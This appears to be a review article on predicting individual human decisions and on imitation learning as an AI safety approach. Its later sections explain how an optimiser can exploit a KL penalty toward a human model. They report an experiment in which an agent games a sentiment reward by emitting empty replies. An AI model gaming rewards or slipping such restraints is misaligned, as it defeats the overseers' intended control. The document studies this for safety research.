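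*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest open test, a challenge in which 147 researchers predicted whether Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child between 2021 and 2023. Some models used a detailed survey, and others used government registers that covered the whole population and mostly went back to the mid-1990s. Neither approach predicted births better than the other.

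| | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| People in the training data with known outcomes | 987 | about 4 million |
| Share of people who had a child | 22% | 15% |
| Precision of the best model | 91% | 55% |
| Recall of the best model | 66% | 64% |
| F1 of the best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| F1 from a few demographic facts | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| F1 from stated intentions alone | 0.64 | none |
| Estimated highest possible F1 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

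The best models in both parts combined many decision trees. A transformer and a fine-tuned language model each scored 0.57 on the register data. The best register model was right about 87% of people, compared with 85% for simply predicting that nobody would have a child.

The register model was trained on four thousand times as many people as the survey model, but its predictions were no better. Births were more common in the survey sample, which raises F1, but the survey model still did at least as well after Sivak and colleagues adjusted for that. It also had a lower squared error when both models made predictions for the same people. Adding more people would hardly have helped the register model, which had nearly stopped improving by 100,000 people.

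The survey's main advantage was that it asked people whether they intended to have a child, and when. Predictions based on that answer alone had an F1 of 0.64, and only 38% of the submitted models did better. When Sivak and colleagues removed the answer from two of the models, accuracy dropped substantially, and the other variables could not make up for the loss. As with digital twins, people's answers helped most when they were directly relevant to the outcome being predicted.

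Some of the remaining error was due to chance. To estimate how much, Sivak and colleagues simulated people whose age, partnership and intentions were known. Everyone who had a partner and wanted a child tried continuously, while conception, pregnancy loss and contraceptive failure happened at random. A model given all three facts could reach an F1 of between 0.86 and 0.96, depending on the sample and on how many births result from contraceptive failure. The real limit is probably lower, because people's intentions and partners also change. But a model imitating a woman would only have to predict her decision to try for a child, not whether she conceives.

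### Options and reasons that the records miss

In an experiment with gambles, the researcher knows exactly which options a person had, whereas a log of everyday behaviour mostly records only the option they chose. The shopping studies also recorded the web page, but Lu and colleagues note that their models received its code without the product photos and layout that shoppers respond to. The log also wouldn't show whether a shopper had seen the same product for less in a shop. Shaikh and colleagues likewise acknowledge that a screen gives only a narrow view of a person's circumstances.

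Reasons are even harder to observe. Wang and colleagues' plugin occasionally asked shoppers why they had just done something, and collected 604 answers for 28,904 actions. To train *Customer-R1*, the researchers had another language model write the missing reasons after seeing what each shopper did. Lu and colleagues also used invented reasons, which raised exact accuracy from 16.7% to 17.3%. They say these reasons are meant to improve predictions and don't reproduce what the person was thinking.

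Not knowing why people act as they do matters most when circumstances change. Two employees may both leave the office at five every day, one because she dislikes overtime and the other because she has to collect her son from nursery. Their records look the same, and a model could predict both perfectly for years. If the nursery starts closing at seven, only one of them will stay late, and a model couldn't tell which from their records.

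The same problem arises with things a person has never done. Someone who has never read a colleague's private messages may be unwilling to, or may never have had access. If a model imitating her has access to everyone's messages, it can't determine from the record of her behaviour whether she would read them.

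## Considered decisions: court votes and medical choices

Phone logs and shopping records mostly capture quick decisions and leave out people's reasons. AI safety proposals usually need a person's judgement after careful thought. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) argue that imitating human decisions is a promising route to safe AI only if the system imitates *slow judgements*, which may involve long reasoning, research and discussion with other people. Judges make slow judgements and publish their reasons. Patients sometimes make them about their own treatment, and researchers have tested how well relatives can predict these decisions.

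### Votes on the US Supreme Court

Each US Supreme Court justice votes on whether a lower court's ruling should stand. *The Next Evolution of SCOTUS Predictions* (Blackman, 2014) reports that an algorithm correctly predicted 70.9% of more than 68,000 votes cast since 1953, using only information available before each decision. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) extended the method to more than 240,000 votes. That version was over 70% accurate for the years 1816 to 2015, according to Illinois Tech's *Researchers Predict SCOTUS Decisions With Improved Accuracy*.

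Much of this accuracy came from predicting that the Court would rule as it usually does. On cases from the past century, Katz and colleagues' model beat a simple baseline by only about 5%. The baseline guessed whichever outcome had been more common recently, and the researchers had tuned it with hindsight, which made it harder to beat.

A correctly predicted vote may also reveal little about the justice who cast it. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that many cases end unanimously or nearly so, and in a unanimous case anyone who predicts the ruling gets every vote right. *DRAssist* (2025) describes a method by Guimerà and Sales-Pardo that predicted 83% of votes without using the content of the cases. It used the justices' past votes and the votes of the other eight justices in the same case. A model imitating one justice on its own wouldn't have those eight votes.

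Divided cases are a better test of individual prediction. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, used 110 cases, each with one majority opinion and one dissent. They asked ten language models whether the judge who wrote each opinion would answer yes or no to the case's main legal question. The two judges always disagreed, so an average-person baseline, which gives both the same answer, scores exactly 50%.

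The models received a profile of each justice but not the justice's name. The profile was based on opinions the justice had written earlier and rated the justice on 14 scales, such as whether to follow a law's text or its purpose and how far to defer to the government.

| | Majority authors | Dissenters | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten models, no profile | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| Average of ten models, with profile | 82.9% | 40.6% | 61.7% |
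| Best model (Gemini 3.7 Flash), with profile | 89.1% | 53.3% | 71.2% |

The profiles clearly helped, but the average model still got most dissents wrong. Those votes would matter most to someone who picks a judge to imitate because she stands up to her colleagues.

The top row also suggests that the models had learned the rulings in training. With no information about the justice, they gave the Court's answer 90.9% of the time, while always giving the more common answer, "yes" or "no", would have matched it only 57.3% of the time. Good legal reasoning could explain some of this accuracy, but probably not all of it, because the cases divided the justices. The Court had decided all the cases by June 2025, before the developers released these models, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models mostly recalled the outcomes.

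This leakage could raise or lower the scores. A model that has memorised a case might identify the dissenter from the profile and reproduce the recorded vote, which would overstate its predictive ability. Or it might reproduce the Court's ruling and ignore what the profile suggests about a dissenter. Testing models on cases the Court hasn't yet decided would avoid both problems.

Most of the gain from the profiles remained when Zheng and colleagues removed the conservative-to-liberal scale, one of 14. In a version that gave more weight to recent opinions, the average gain over the 50% baseline fell from 11.9 to 10.1 percentage points. Politics might still explain the gain, because the other scales may also carry political information. American judges who favour a law's text over its purpose, for example, tend to be conservative.

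### How well relatives know a patient's wishes

Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, report that a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults can't make their own decisions when key choices arise. In these cases, hospitals have long relied on a surrogate, often a relative, who tries to choose what the patient would have chosen.

In 2006, David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. Patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and surrogates separately predicted their answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* reports a total of 19,526 pairs of answers from 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. More than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment needed to keep the patient alive. The surrogates were right 68% of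 the time, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, and surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than those assigned by law.

Even 68% may overstate how well surrogates know the individual. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs considered four choices that might follow a stroke. The surrogates were right 76.5% of the time, but guessing the more common answer for everyone would have been right 81% of the time, based on the study's counts.

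| Hypothetical choice | Surrogates | Commoner answer for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Procedure to remove the clot or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| Joining a standard trial or taking the drug | 74% | 78.5% |
| Joining an adaptive trial or taking the drug | 49% | 58% |

Only five of the 200 patients would have refused the drug in the first scenario, and the surrogates identified one of them. People who had known the patient for years were therefore less accurate than a guess based on the average patient, as were the entrants in CPC18 and the digital twins. But few families discuss whether they would join a clinical trial, so surrogates may do better on more familiar questions.

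The 2006 review found no significant improvement in prediction accuracy from earlier discussions of treatment. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a study in which earlier discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy, but that study included only 50 pairs, and families who talk about treatment may differ in other ways from those who don't.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most people's wishes for end-of-life care stayed stable, but about 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably. Some of the surrogates' errors may therefore be unavoidable. The two reviews measured different things, so their figures do not show that surrogates have nearly reached a test-retest ceiling of 70%.

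### Statistical and personal predictors

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor. It would use survey responses from many people about hypothetical treatments to estimate a patient's preferences, based on facts such as age, education and religion. Critics objected that this treats the patient as a typical member of a group. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a personalised version that would use a language model further trained on the patient's own emails, posts or medical records. They have not yet finished and tested a detailed prototype.

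Georg Starke and colleagues tested simpler models on 1,811 people in Switzerland, predicting whether each would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports an accuracy of up to 70.6%. All three models, which used increasingly personal information, were more accurate than the participants' partners. *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a Code & Cure podcast about the study, says the partners were right about 58% of the time and that many of them answered "I don't know". This may explain part of the models' lead, since the models always made a prediction.

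According to the podcast, demographics such as age and sex were the strongest predictors, ahead of medical history and personal values. So the models may have succeeded mainly by learning what similar people want. Judging how much they learned about individuals would also require the average-person baseline's score.

A much smaller study, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), produced a higher figure. Fifteen people trained an AI agent to speak for them in medical decisions, and their agreement with the agent was 86.7%. Agreeing with an agent they had just trained was easier than the surrogates' task, in which surrogates and the people they represented answered separately.

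Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that personalised predictors face a dilemma. If a patient's emails contain clear evidence of her wishes, her family can read them directly. If they don't, the model can only rely on what people like her tend to want and present it as her own view. This argument overlooks cases where many weak clues together provide useful evidence that no reader would notice. But the digital twins extracted little from such clues unless the record bore directly on the question, which suggests that such cases are rare for now.

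Funer and Hempeler point out that patients make a decision when they write an advance directive with instructions for their care, whereas even an accurate prediction is only evidence of what they would have decided. They consider helping more people record their wishes at least as important as predicting those wishes.

### Whether models expect people to be too rational

Current language models can write out intermediate steps before they answer. When a model predicts a considered decision, these steps might help it follow the person's thinking, but they might also lead it to the best answer instead of the one that person would choose.

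Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 of the online gambling problems that Bourgin and colleagues had released. After reasoning, GPT-4o made predictions that had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the option with the higher expected value, while people's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that strategy. When asked to predict what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o gave answers that were less rational and closer to what people had done.

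Reasoning nevertheless made the predictions track people's choices better across problems. The table compares each model's predictions with the share of people who chose each gamble.

| Model | Correlation without reasoning | Correlation with reasoning | Squared error without reasoning | Squared error with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.128 | 0.197 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.114 | 0.163 |
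| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.137 | 0.160 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.199 | 0.164 |

With reasoning, the correlations rose for all four models, but the squared error got worse for three. Without reasoning, a model gave varying answers to the same problem, so their average could reflect a split population. With reasoning, the answers never varied in a check on 1,000 problems, so the model in effect predicted that everyone would choose the same gamble. GPT-4o's error fell only because Liu and colleagues had sampled its answer without reasoning just once per problem, which made its error without reasoning unusually large.

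Some of the gap between models and people may be due to participants' carelessness. Thomas and colleagues suspected that some participants in this dataset were guessing, and a person who thinks hard about a decision would guess less.

People also expect each other to be more rational than they are. When Liu and colleagues asked models to infer a person's preferences from their choices, GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human judges. Because people share this error, they could miss it when they judge an imitator by whether its decisions seem human.

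Tests of newer models gave similar results. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) studied eight reasoning models in a task where players gather information before a final choice. With longer reasoning, the models had almost perfect memory and made more decisive choices, unlike people. Centaur also failed to reproduce the human strategy and performed near chance. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), models playing students with a particular misconception tended to drop it and solve the problem. *SimBench* (2025) found that extra reasoning had almost no effect when models simulated groups of people. One model's score rose from 27.8 to 29.0 and another's fell from 40.8 to 39.5.

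Reasoning can improve predictions if a model learns how people reason. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) rewarded a model for reasoning that led to correct predictions of people's risky choices, and the model's predictions improved. In *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026), the reasons people gave for their reactions to product ideas also improved predictions, but reasons invented by a language model often made them worse. The model tended to repeat a product's selling points even for people who had rejected the product because of them.

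Models' tendency to overestimate how rational people are may cause fewer wrong predictions when the person has time to think, since reflection removes some of the mistakes that models fail to predict. But two justices can reason carefully from the same facts and still disagree because their values differ, and a model that expects both to choose the best answer will be wrong about at least one of them.

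### Judgements after long reflection

Evans and colleagues tried to measure slow judgements directly. They collected about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people on two tasks. In one, people estimated quantities to answer questions such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. In the other, they judged whether politicians' statements were true, and they could search the web. Participants gave a probability after 15 or 30 seconds, then revised it twice over the next few minutes. The researchers tried to predict the final answers, and the table gives the mean squared errors.

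| Prediction | Political statements | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Everyone is certain of the correct answer | 0.242 | 0.216 |
| Average answer people give when the statement is true, or when it is false | 0.112 | 0.111 |
| Other people's answers to the same question, ignoring who is answering | 0.123 | 0.098 |
| Best method that used the person's identity | 0.124 | 0.102 |

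Predicting that everyone would be certain of the truth did much worse than always predicting 50%, so assuming too much rationality can make predictions much less accurate. Knowing who was answering did not improve predictions. But half the participants had answered five questions or fewer, and Evans and colleagues could barely distinguish differences between people from noise. They concluded that the dataset was a poor test of the problem.

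The researchers had hoped to save money by training mostly on quick judgements. When they hid about 97% of the slow judgements in the training data, the error of the method that ignored identity rose only from 0.123 to 0.127 for political statements and from 0.098 to 0.114 for estimates. But people's answers often changed little after a few more minutes, so the experiment couldn't show whether quick judgements predict what someone would conclude after a week of research.

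Longer deliberation is expensive to study, and existing records rarely show how long people deliberated. Academic reviewers, for example, don't reveal whether they spent ten minutes or two hours on a paper, as Evans and colleagues note. A justice votes after months of work, but her vote shows only what she concluded in the time she had.

Medicine has a similar problem. Earp and colleagues explain that nobody can ask an incapacitated patient whether a prediction is right. Illness may change a patient who recovers, so her later answer doesn't settle what she would have said before. Researchers therefore test predictors on healthy people's answers to hypothetical questions, and people may give those answers quickly.

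Predictions of what someone would conclude after a year of reflection are even harder to check. Suppose two models predict a woman's judgements equally well after a minute, an hour and a day, but disagree about what she would think after a year. Her record gives no reason to prefer either model. On a factual question, researchers might check the predictions against the truth instead, if long reflection would lead her to it, but they have no such substitute on a question of values.

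A person could spend a year reflecting on a question, and her conclusion would be one real answer to score the models against. But it might depend on which books she read first or whom she happened to talk to. A retest would normally show how much an answer depends on such accidents, but she can't reflect on the question again as the person she was before that year.

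## Mathematical results on acting from imperfect imitation

When a system acts on its predictions, a mistake affects what happens next as well as the system's accuracy score. Suppose a model has learned to drive from recordings of a careful driver who always stays in the middle of her lane. If it makes a small steering error and the car drifts towards the kerb, the recordings contain no example of how she would get back, because she was never there. Another mistake is now more likely, and it would take the car even further from the situations in the recordings.

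Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. Take a task with $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1. An imitator has learned from recordings alone, and it picks a different action from the demonstrator in a share ε of the situations that she meets. If $J$ is the expected total cost, then

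$$J(\text{imitator}) \le J(\text{demonstrator}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The imitator departs from her at most $T\varepsilon$ times on average, and each departure can add cost on up to $T$ steps. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.01, the extra cost could be as high as 100, the maximum for the whole task. Accuracy of 99% on recorded behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee any level of performance on this task.

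Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the bound can't be improved without further assumptions. The worst case is an imitator that always gets the first step wrong but would get the other 99 right if it were still in the demonstrator's position. It scores 99% on the recordings and can fail at every step when it acts alone. They also cite a less extreme example, in which a model predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. With the same 1% error rate, their formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps when the model works from its own earlier outputs, compared with one mistake when it always sees the correct previous item.

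### Consulting the demonstrator during training

Ross and colleagues' remedy, called DAgger, is to find out what the demonstrator would do in the situations that the imitator gets itself into:

1. Record the demonstrator doing the task, and train an imitator on the recordings.
2. Let the imitator do the task, and note every situation it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator what she would do in each of those situations.
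4. Add her answers to the earlier data and train a new imitator on all of it.
5. Repeat from step 2 many times, then keep the imitator that does best in validation.

If an imitator disagrees with the demonstrator in a share $\varepsilon$ of the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost over $T$ steps is at most $uT\varepsilon$. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action could add to the total cost if the demonstrator took over immediately afterwards. To prove this, Ross and colleagues start with the demonstrator doing the whole task and hand it to the imitator one step at a time. Each handover adds at most $u$ times the chance that the two disagree at that step.

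With $T$ = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound on the extra cost is $u$. If the driver could steer back to the middle of the lane straight away, $u$ would be about 1. If the wrong action took the car over a cliff, $u$ could be 100, and consulting her would not improve the guarantee. The comparison with the earlier bound also slightly favours consulting her, because the imitator's error rate may be higher in the situations it reaches than on the recordings.

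DAgger outperformed earlier methods in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros., where a crash during training does no harm. Outside a game, step 2 means letting a poor imitator act when its mistakes can have real consequences. Step 3 relies on the demonstrator's answers about situations she didn't get into herself, and those answers may differ from what she would really do.

These bounds treat each action as right or wrong, but a robot's movements never exactly match a person's. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) shows that in this setting errors can grow as $2^T$. A gap of one millimetre that doubled at every step would exceed a metre after ten steps.

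### When longer tasks do no extra harm

The quadratic bound uses only the average error rate per step, so it doesn't account for how errors are distributed across sessions. An error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps could mean that the imitator errs once in every session, or that it errs at every step of one session in a hundred and never in the rest. The average extra loss per session could be 100 in the first case but is at most 1 in the second.

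Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, therefore bound the chance that the imitator departs from the demonstrator anywhere in a session. Until the first departure, both of them pass through the same situations, so this chance is the same whichever of them is acting. They train the imitator by minimising negative log-likelihood over whole sessions. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, and her policy is one of $M$ candidates that the imitator considers, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

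$$\text{shortfall} \le \frac{8R\,\ln(2M/\delta)}{n}$$

The shortfall is how much less reward the imitator earns than the demonstrator, $R$ is the most anyone could earn in a session, and $n$ is the number of recorded sessions. With a million candidates and 95% confidence, about 14,000 sessions guarantee a shortfall of at most 1% of $R$, whether a session has ten steps or ten thousand. If longer sessions put more reward at stake, $R$ grows with the number of steps, $T$, but the shortfall grows only in proportion to $T$. Each candidate must also use a single rule throughout a session. If candidates could use a different rule at each step, their number, $M$, would grow so fast with $T$ that the quadratic growth would return.

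People don't always do the same thing in the same situation. Foster and colleagues prove that when a demonstrator acts partly at random, the shortfall shrinks only with the square root of the number of sessions. When every step carries its own reward, the number of sessions needed can again grow with $T^2$, even if the imitator can consult the demonstrator. It grows only in proportion to $T$ if no single action changes the total reward much.

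In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, imitators did about as well on long sessions as on short ones. But each imitator was a neural network with the same architecture as its demonstrator, so an exact copy was always possible, which nobody can guarantee when the demonstrator is a person.

### When none of the models fits the person

A model may be unable to represent how the demonstrator behaves, or the demonstrator may act on information that the model doesn't receive. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) compares the trained model in such cases with the best model that training could have chosen. It shows that any method that adds up a separate error for each step, as language model training does, can have an error about $T$ times as large as the best model's. DAgger-style methods have the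 same limit. The recordings contain enough information to avoid this larger error, but the known method for extracting it is computationally impractical.

*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which rare behaviour causes the problem. In 99 sessions out of 100, a woman presses one of two keys at random 100 times, and in the remaining session she presses the right-hand key every time. The model has a single adjustable number, θ, between 0 and 1.

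| Prediction | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the right-hand key, ordinary session | 50% | 52.5% |
| Chance of the right-hand key, rare session | 50% | 73% |
| Average negative log-likelihood per session | 69.3 | 69.1 |

The model is exactly correct about ordinary sessions when θ is 0, but training sets θ to 1 because that scores better. Poor predictions in the rare session add up over 100 keypresses, so improving them outweighs a small bias in all the other sessions. The improvement has no practical value, because at θ = 1 the model would reproduce the rare session only about once in 40 trillion attempts. It is also now biased to the right in every ordinary session.

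For a class of simple models of two-way choices, Jiang and colleagues found a fast algorithm that limits the growth in error to a factor of about $\sqrt{T}$ for a task with $T$ steps. Ignoring constants, that is roughly 10 instead of 100 for a task with 100 steps. They also proved, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly, that no fast algorithm that must choose one of these models can do better in general.

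Consulting the demonstrator doesn't fully solve the problem either. Li and Zhang (2022) prove in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* that if a learner has to pick one policy from a fixed set in each round of training, and the demonstrator's policy isn't in the set, the learner's average error may never approach that of the best policy in the set. The error can approach that level if the learner instead draws a policy from the set at random at every step.

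### Careless demonstrators and changed surroundings

Foster and colleagues' imitator tries to reproduce everything the demonstrator does, including her slips. Learning her intended behaviour instead takes much more data. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a demonstrator who takes her intended action with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise slips. An imitator that learns only from recordings may need an amount of data that grows as $(1-\eta)^{-T}$ to match what she would achieve without slips.

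The rarity of sessions without slips helps explain why. If she slips on 5% of her actions, about one 100-step session in 170 has no slips. At 10%, it is about one in 38,000. If an imitator can ask her about the situations it reaches, the data it needs grow only with about the square of the number of steps, even though her answers also contain slips.

That result assumes it is known how often she slips and what she does when she slips. Sriraman and colleagues extend it to unknown slips if her intended action is always the same in a given situation and the slips aren't too common. No such method can correct a mistake that she makes most of the time, because the data would look the same if the mistake were her intention.

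The guarantees so far also assume that the imitator will work in the environment it trained in. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, drop this assumption and let the imitator stop. Their algorithm compares its policy with a few others that also fit all the recordings and stops at the first situation where any of them would act differently. They prove that it rarely stops in the original environment and that, in a new one, it does nearly as well as the demonstrator until it stops.

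The algorithm needs data on which situations the demonstrator encounters in the new environment, but not on what she does in them. The guarantee also doesn't cover anything that happens after the imitator stops. Goel and colleagues give the example of a car trained on dry roads that pulls over in a blizzard, but a car that stopped in the middle of a motorway would count as equally successful under the theorem.

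### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Cohen and Hutter, with Neel Nanda, designed an imitator that hands the decision to the demonstrator when it is unsure. It never has a separate training phase, and it doesn't need an environment that restarts after a mistake. It works as follows:

1. Start with a list of policies that the demonstrator might have, and give each one a *prior weight*, the probability that it is hers before any evidence.
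2. Whenever she chooses an action, raise the weights of the policies that had given it a high probability and lower the others.
3. Rank the policies by weight. Keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those above it.
4. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the kept policies assigns to it.
5. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. Use what is left over as the probability of asking her to choose.

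Suppose three policies remain and there are two possible actions.

| | Action A | Action B | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Policy 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Policy 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
| Imitator | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

If the policies agreed exactly, the imitator would never ask. If any policy gave an action zero probability, the imitator would never take that action on its own.

Suppose policy 1 is the demonstrator's. Alone, she would choose B 30% of the time. The imitator chooses B itself 30% of the time and asks her in another 50% of cases. She chooses B in 30% of those, so B's total probability is 45%, higher than if she acted alone. But as long as her true policy is among the policies the imitator keeps, asking can at most double an action's probability, and an action she would never take still has a probability of zero.

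Cohen and Hutter tested the method on a made-up travel agency where an employee picks restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator had about half a million candidate policies, including the true one. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it queried the employee an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. In most steps, no client needed a recommendation.

The theorems depend on $w$, the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy. With probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, the imitator never drops that policy. The chance of asking at step $t$, written $q_t$, satisfies

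$$E\left[\sum_t q_t^3\right] \le \frac{|A|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

where $|A|$ is the number of possible actions. Because the sum is finite, asking becomes rarer, though it may never end. If the chance of asking fell as $1/\sqrt{t}$, for example, the sum would be finite, but the imitator would still ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps.

The main safety result is that any event that would be extremely unlikely if the demonstrator acted the whole time is also unlikely with the imitator, provided that the demonstrator's true policy stays among those the imitator keeps. Ross and colleagues' bounds assume a loss of at most 1 per step, which rules out a single action far worse than all ordinary mistakes combined. Cohen and Hutter set no such limit, arguing that a person may have an arbitrarily good reason for giving an action zero probability.

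The guarantee is very weak for anything the demonstrator might conceivably do. Even with favourable numbers (two actions, 100 steps, a prior weight of 0.5 on the true policy and α = 0.01), the theorem's upper bound on the probability of a bad event is below 1 only if the event has a probability under about 10<sup>−4,600</sup> when the demonstrator is in charge. The bound is zero if the event has zero probability when she is in charge.

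The method may work far better than the theorems guarantee. In the travel agency example, the limit on the sum of cubes would be about 10<sup>50</sup> if all the policies started with equal weight, but the actual sum could hardly have exceeded 487. Cohen and Hutter call the dependence on $w$ a weakness and don't know whether a better bound is possible. Dividing α by ten makes the imitator less likely to drop the true policy, but it also makes the limit on asking a thousand times higher.

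Three assumptions matter for applying the theorems to a real person:

- Her true policy must be on the list. Cohen and Hutter concede that this is infeasible in many settings, because a computational model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person.
- The programmers must set α well below $w$, which they don't know.
- For the safety result, the world must respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. Clients who would leave on learning that a machine had written to them break this assumption.

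Within the first of these limits, the theory allows for a demonstrator who acts at random or changes over time. It treats her mistakes as part of her policy, so the imitator will learn to make them too. The guarantee still holds in new situations, because the kept policies will tend to disagree there and the imitator will ask her. This works only if she is available and can answer in time.

### Why staying close to a human model may not restrain an optimiser

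When developers penalise an optimiser (a system trained to maximise reward) for departing from a model of human behaviour, the penalty is usually the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the system takes action $a$ and $\beta(a)$ is the probability that the human model gives it. If the system always takes an action to which the model gives 1%, the penalty is ln 100, or about 4.6 units, called nats. If the model gives the action no chance, the penalty is infinite.

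That would be a strong restraint if the model were exactly right about the trusted person. Suppose she would never read a colleague's private messages, but the model gives a 0.5% probability that she would. A system that reads them 0.5% of the time then incurs no penalty, although its divergence from the person herself is infinite. Training does little to prevent this, because such a small error barely increases the negative log-likelihood.

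Cohen and colleagues prove that an optimiser can exploit this. Their predictor is an ideal one that considers every computable model of the person and gives more weight to models with shorter programs. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Take any model of her that fits the record. Another model behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then switches to earning as much reward as possible.
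2. The second program is longer only by the code that describes the event, the reward and the search for a good plan. If that took 30 bits, the second model's weight would be about a billionth of the first's.
3. Until the event happens, both models make the same predictions, so no amount of past data can reduce the second one's relative weight.
4. When the event happens, the optimiser follows the second model. Its total penalty from then on is at most about 30 bits, or 21 nats, however long it keeps going.

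An imitator that simply drew its actions from the predictor would follow the second model about once in a billion times. The optimiser looks for that possibility and incurs a one-off penalty to make it certain. As the record of the person grows, fewer events remain unprecedented, but simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

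They also tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a conversation, and its reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded. Its total KL divergence from Mixtral's predictions was limited to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, so the student said nothing either, which the reward model scored as neutral. The agent used up most of the 20 nats on its first few empty replies. After those, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no further divergence.

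An agent with a limit of 10 nats can make an event certain even if the predictor gives it only a one in 22,000 chance. This agent also produced many empty replies, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that a real teacher would behave like that in even one conversation in 22,000. Another language model judged the original predictor's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons. Empty replies were no less frequent in longer conversations with the same total limit, so a small average penalty per word is not reassuring.

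The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can easily push a predictor into simple behaviour that people don't show. The behaviour in this case was silence, which is far from catastrophic. The experiment doesn't test whether the most rewarding plans are simple in general, which the proof relies on. The ideal predictor in the theorem is also impossible to compute, so real models may give more or less weight to strange possibilities than it does.

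Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary predictor with a cautious imitator that asks for help. If the person's true policy is among those the imitator keeps under consideration, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. Any limit on divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the person. However, the system must sometimes refuse to act or wait for the person's answer.

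Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a large model. Developers could train several models and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities. Models trained on the same records could all make the same wrong prediction in an unfamiliar situation, and the system would not request help because the models agreed.

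## Whether imitating people would make AI safe, given these errors

How much a wrong prediction matters depends on what the AI does with it. An AI could copy the predicted person's actions, choose the actions she would rate highest, or learn from a large team of copies of her.

### What each proposal has to predict

In *Against mimicry*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls a system that directly imitates its user a "copycat". To define what the user would do in the AI's place, he imagines her operating it by remote control, so her outputs have the same format as the AI's. A perfect copycat would never do anything she wouldn't do, so it wouldn't plot to take over the world unless she would. An imperfect one could word her emails wrongly and do little harm, but it has to be right about actions with serious consequences, especially those she would never take.

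Christiano thinks the idea fails because machines and people have different abilities. In his example, a person stacks some blocks in 3 seconds in 95% of attempts and knocks them over in the other 5%. A robot can knock them over just as she does, but it needs 10 seconds to stack them, and she never takes that long. The robot therefore imitates her most closely by failing every time, because its KL divergence from her is then ln 20, or about 3 nats, but is infinite if it ever stacks the blocks.

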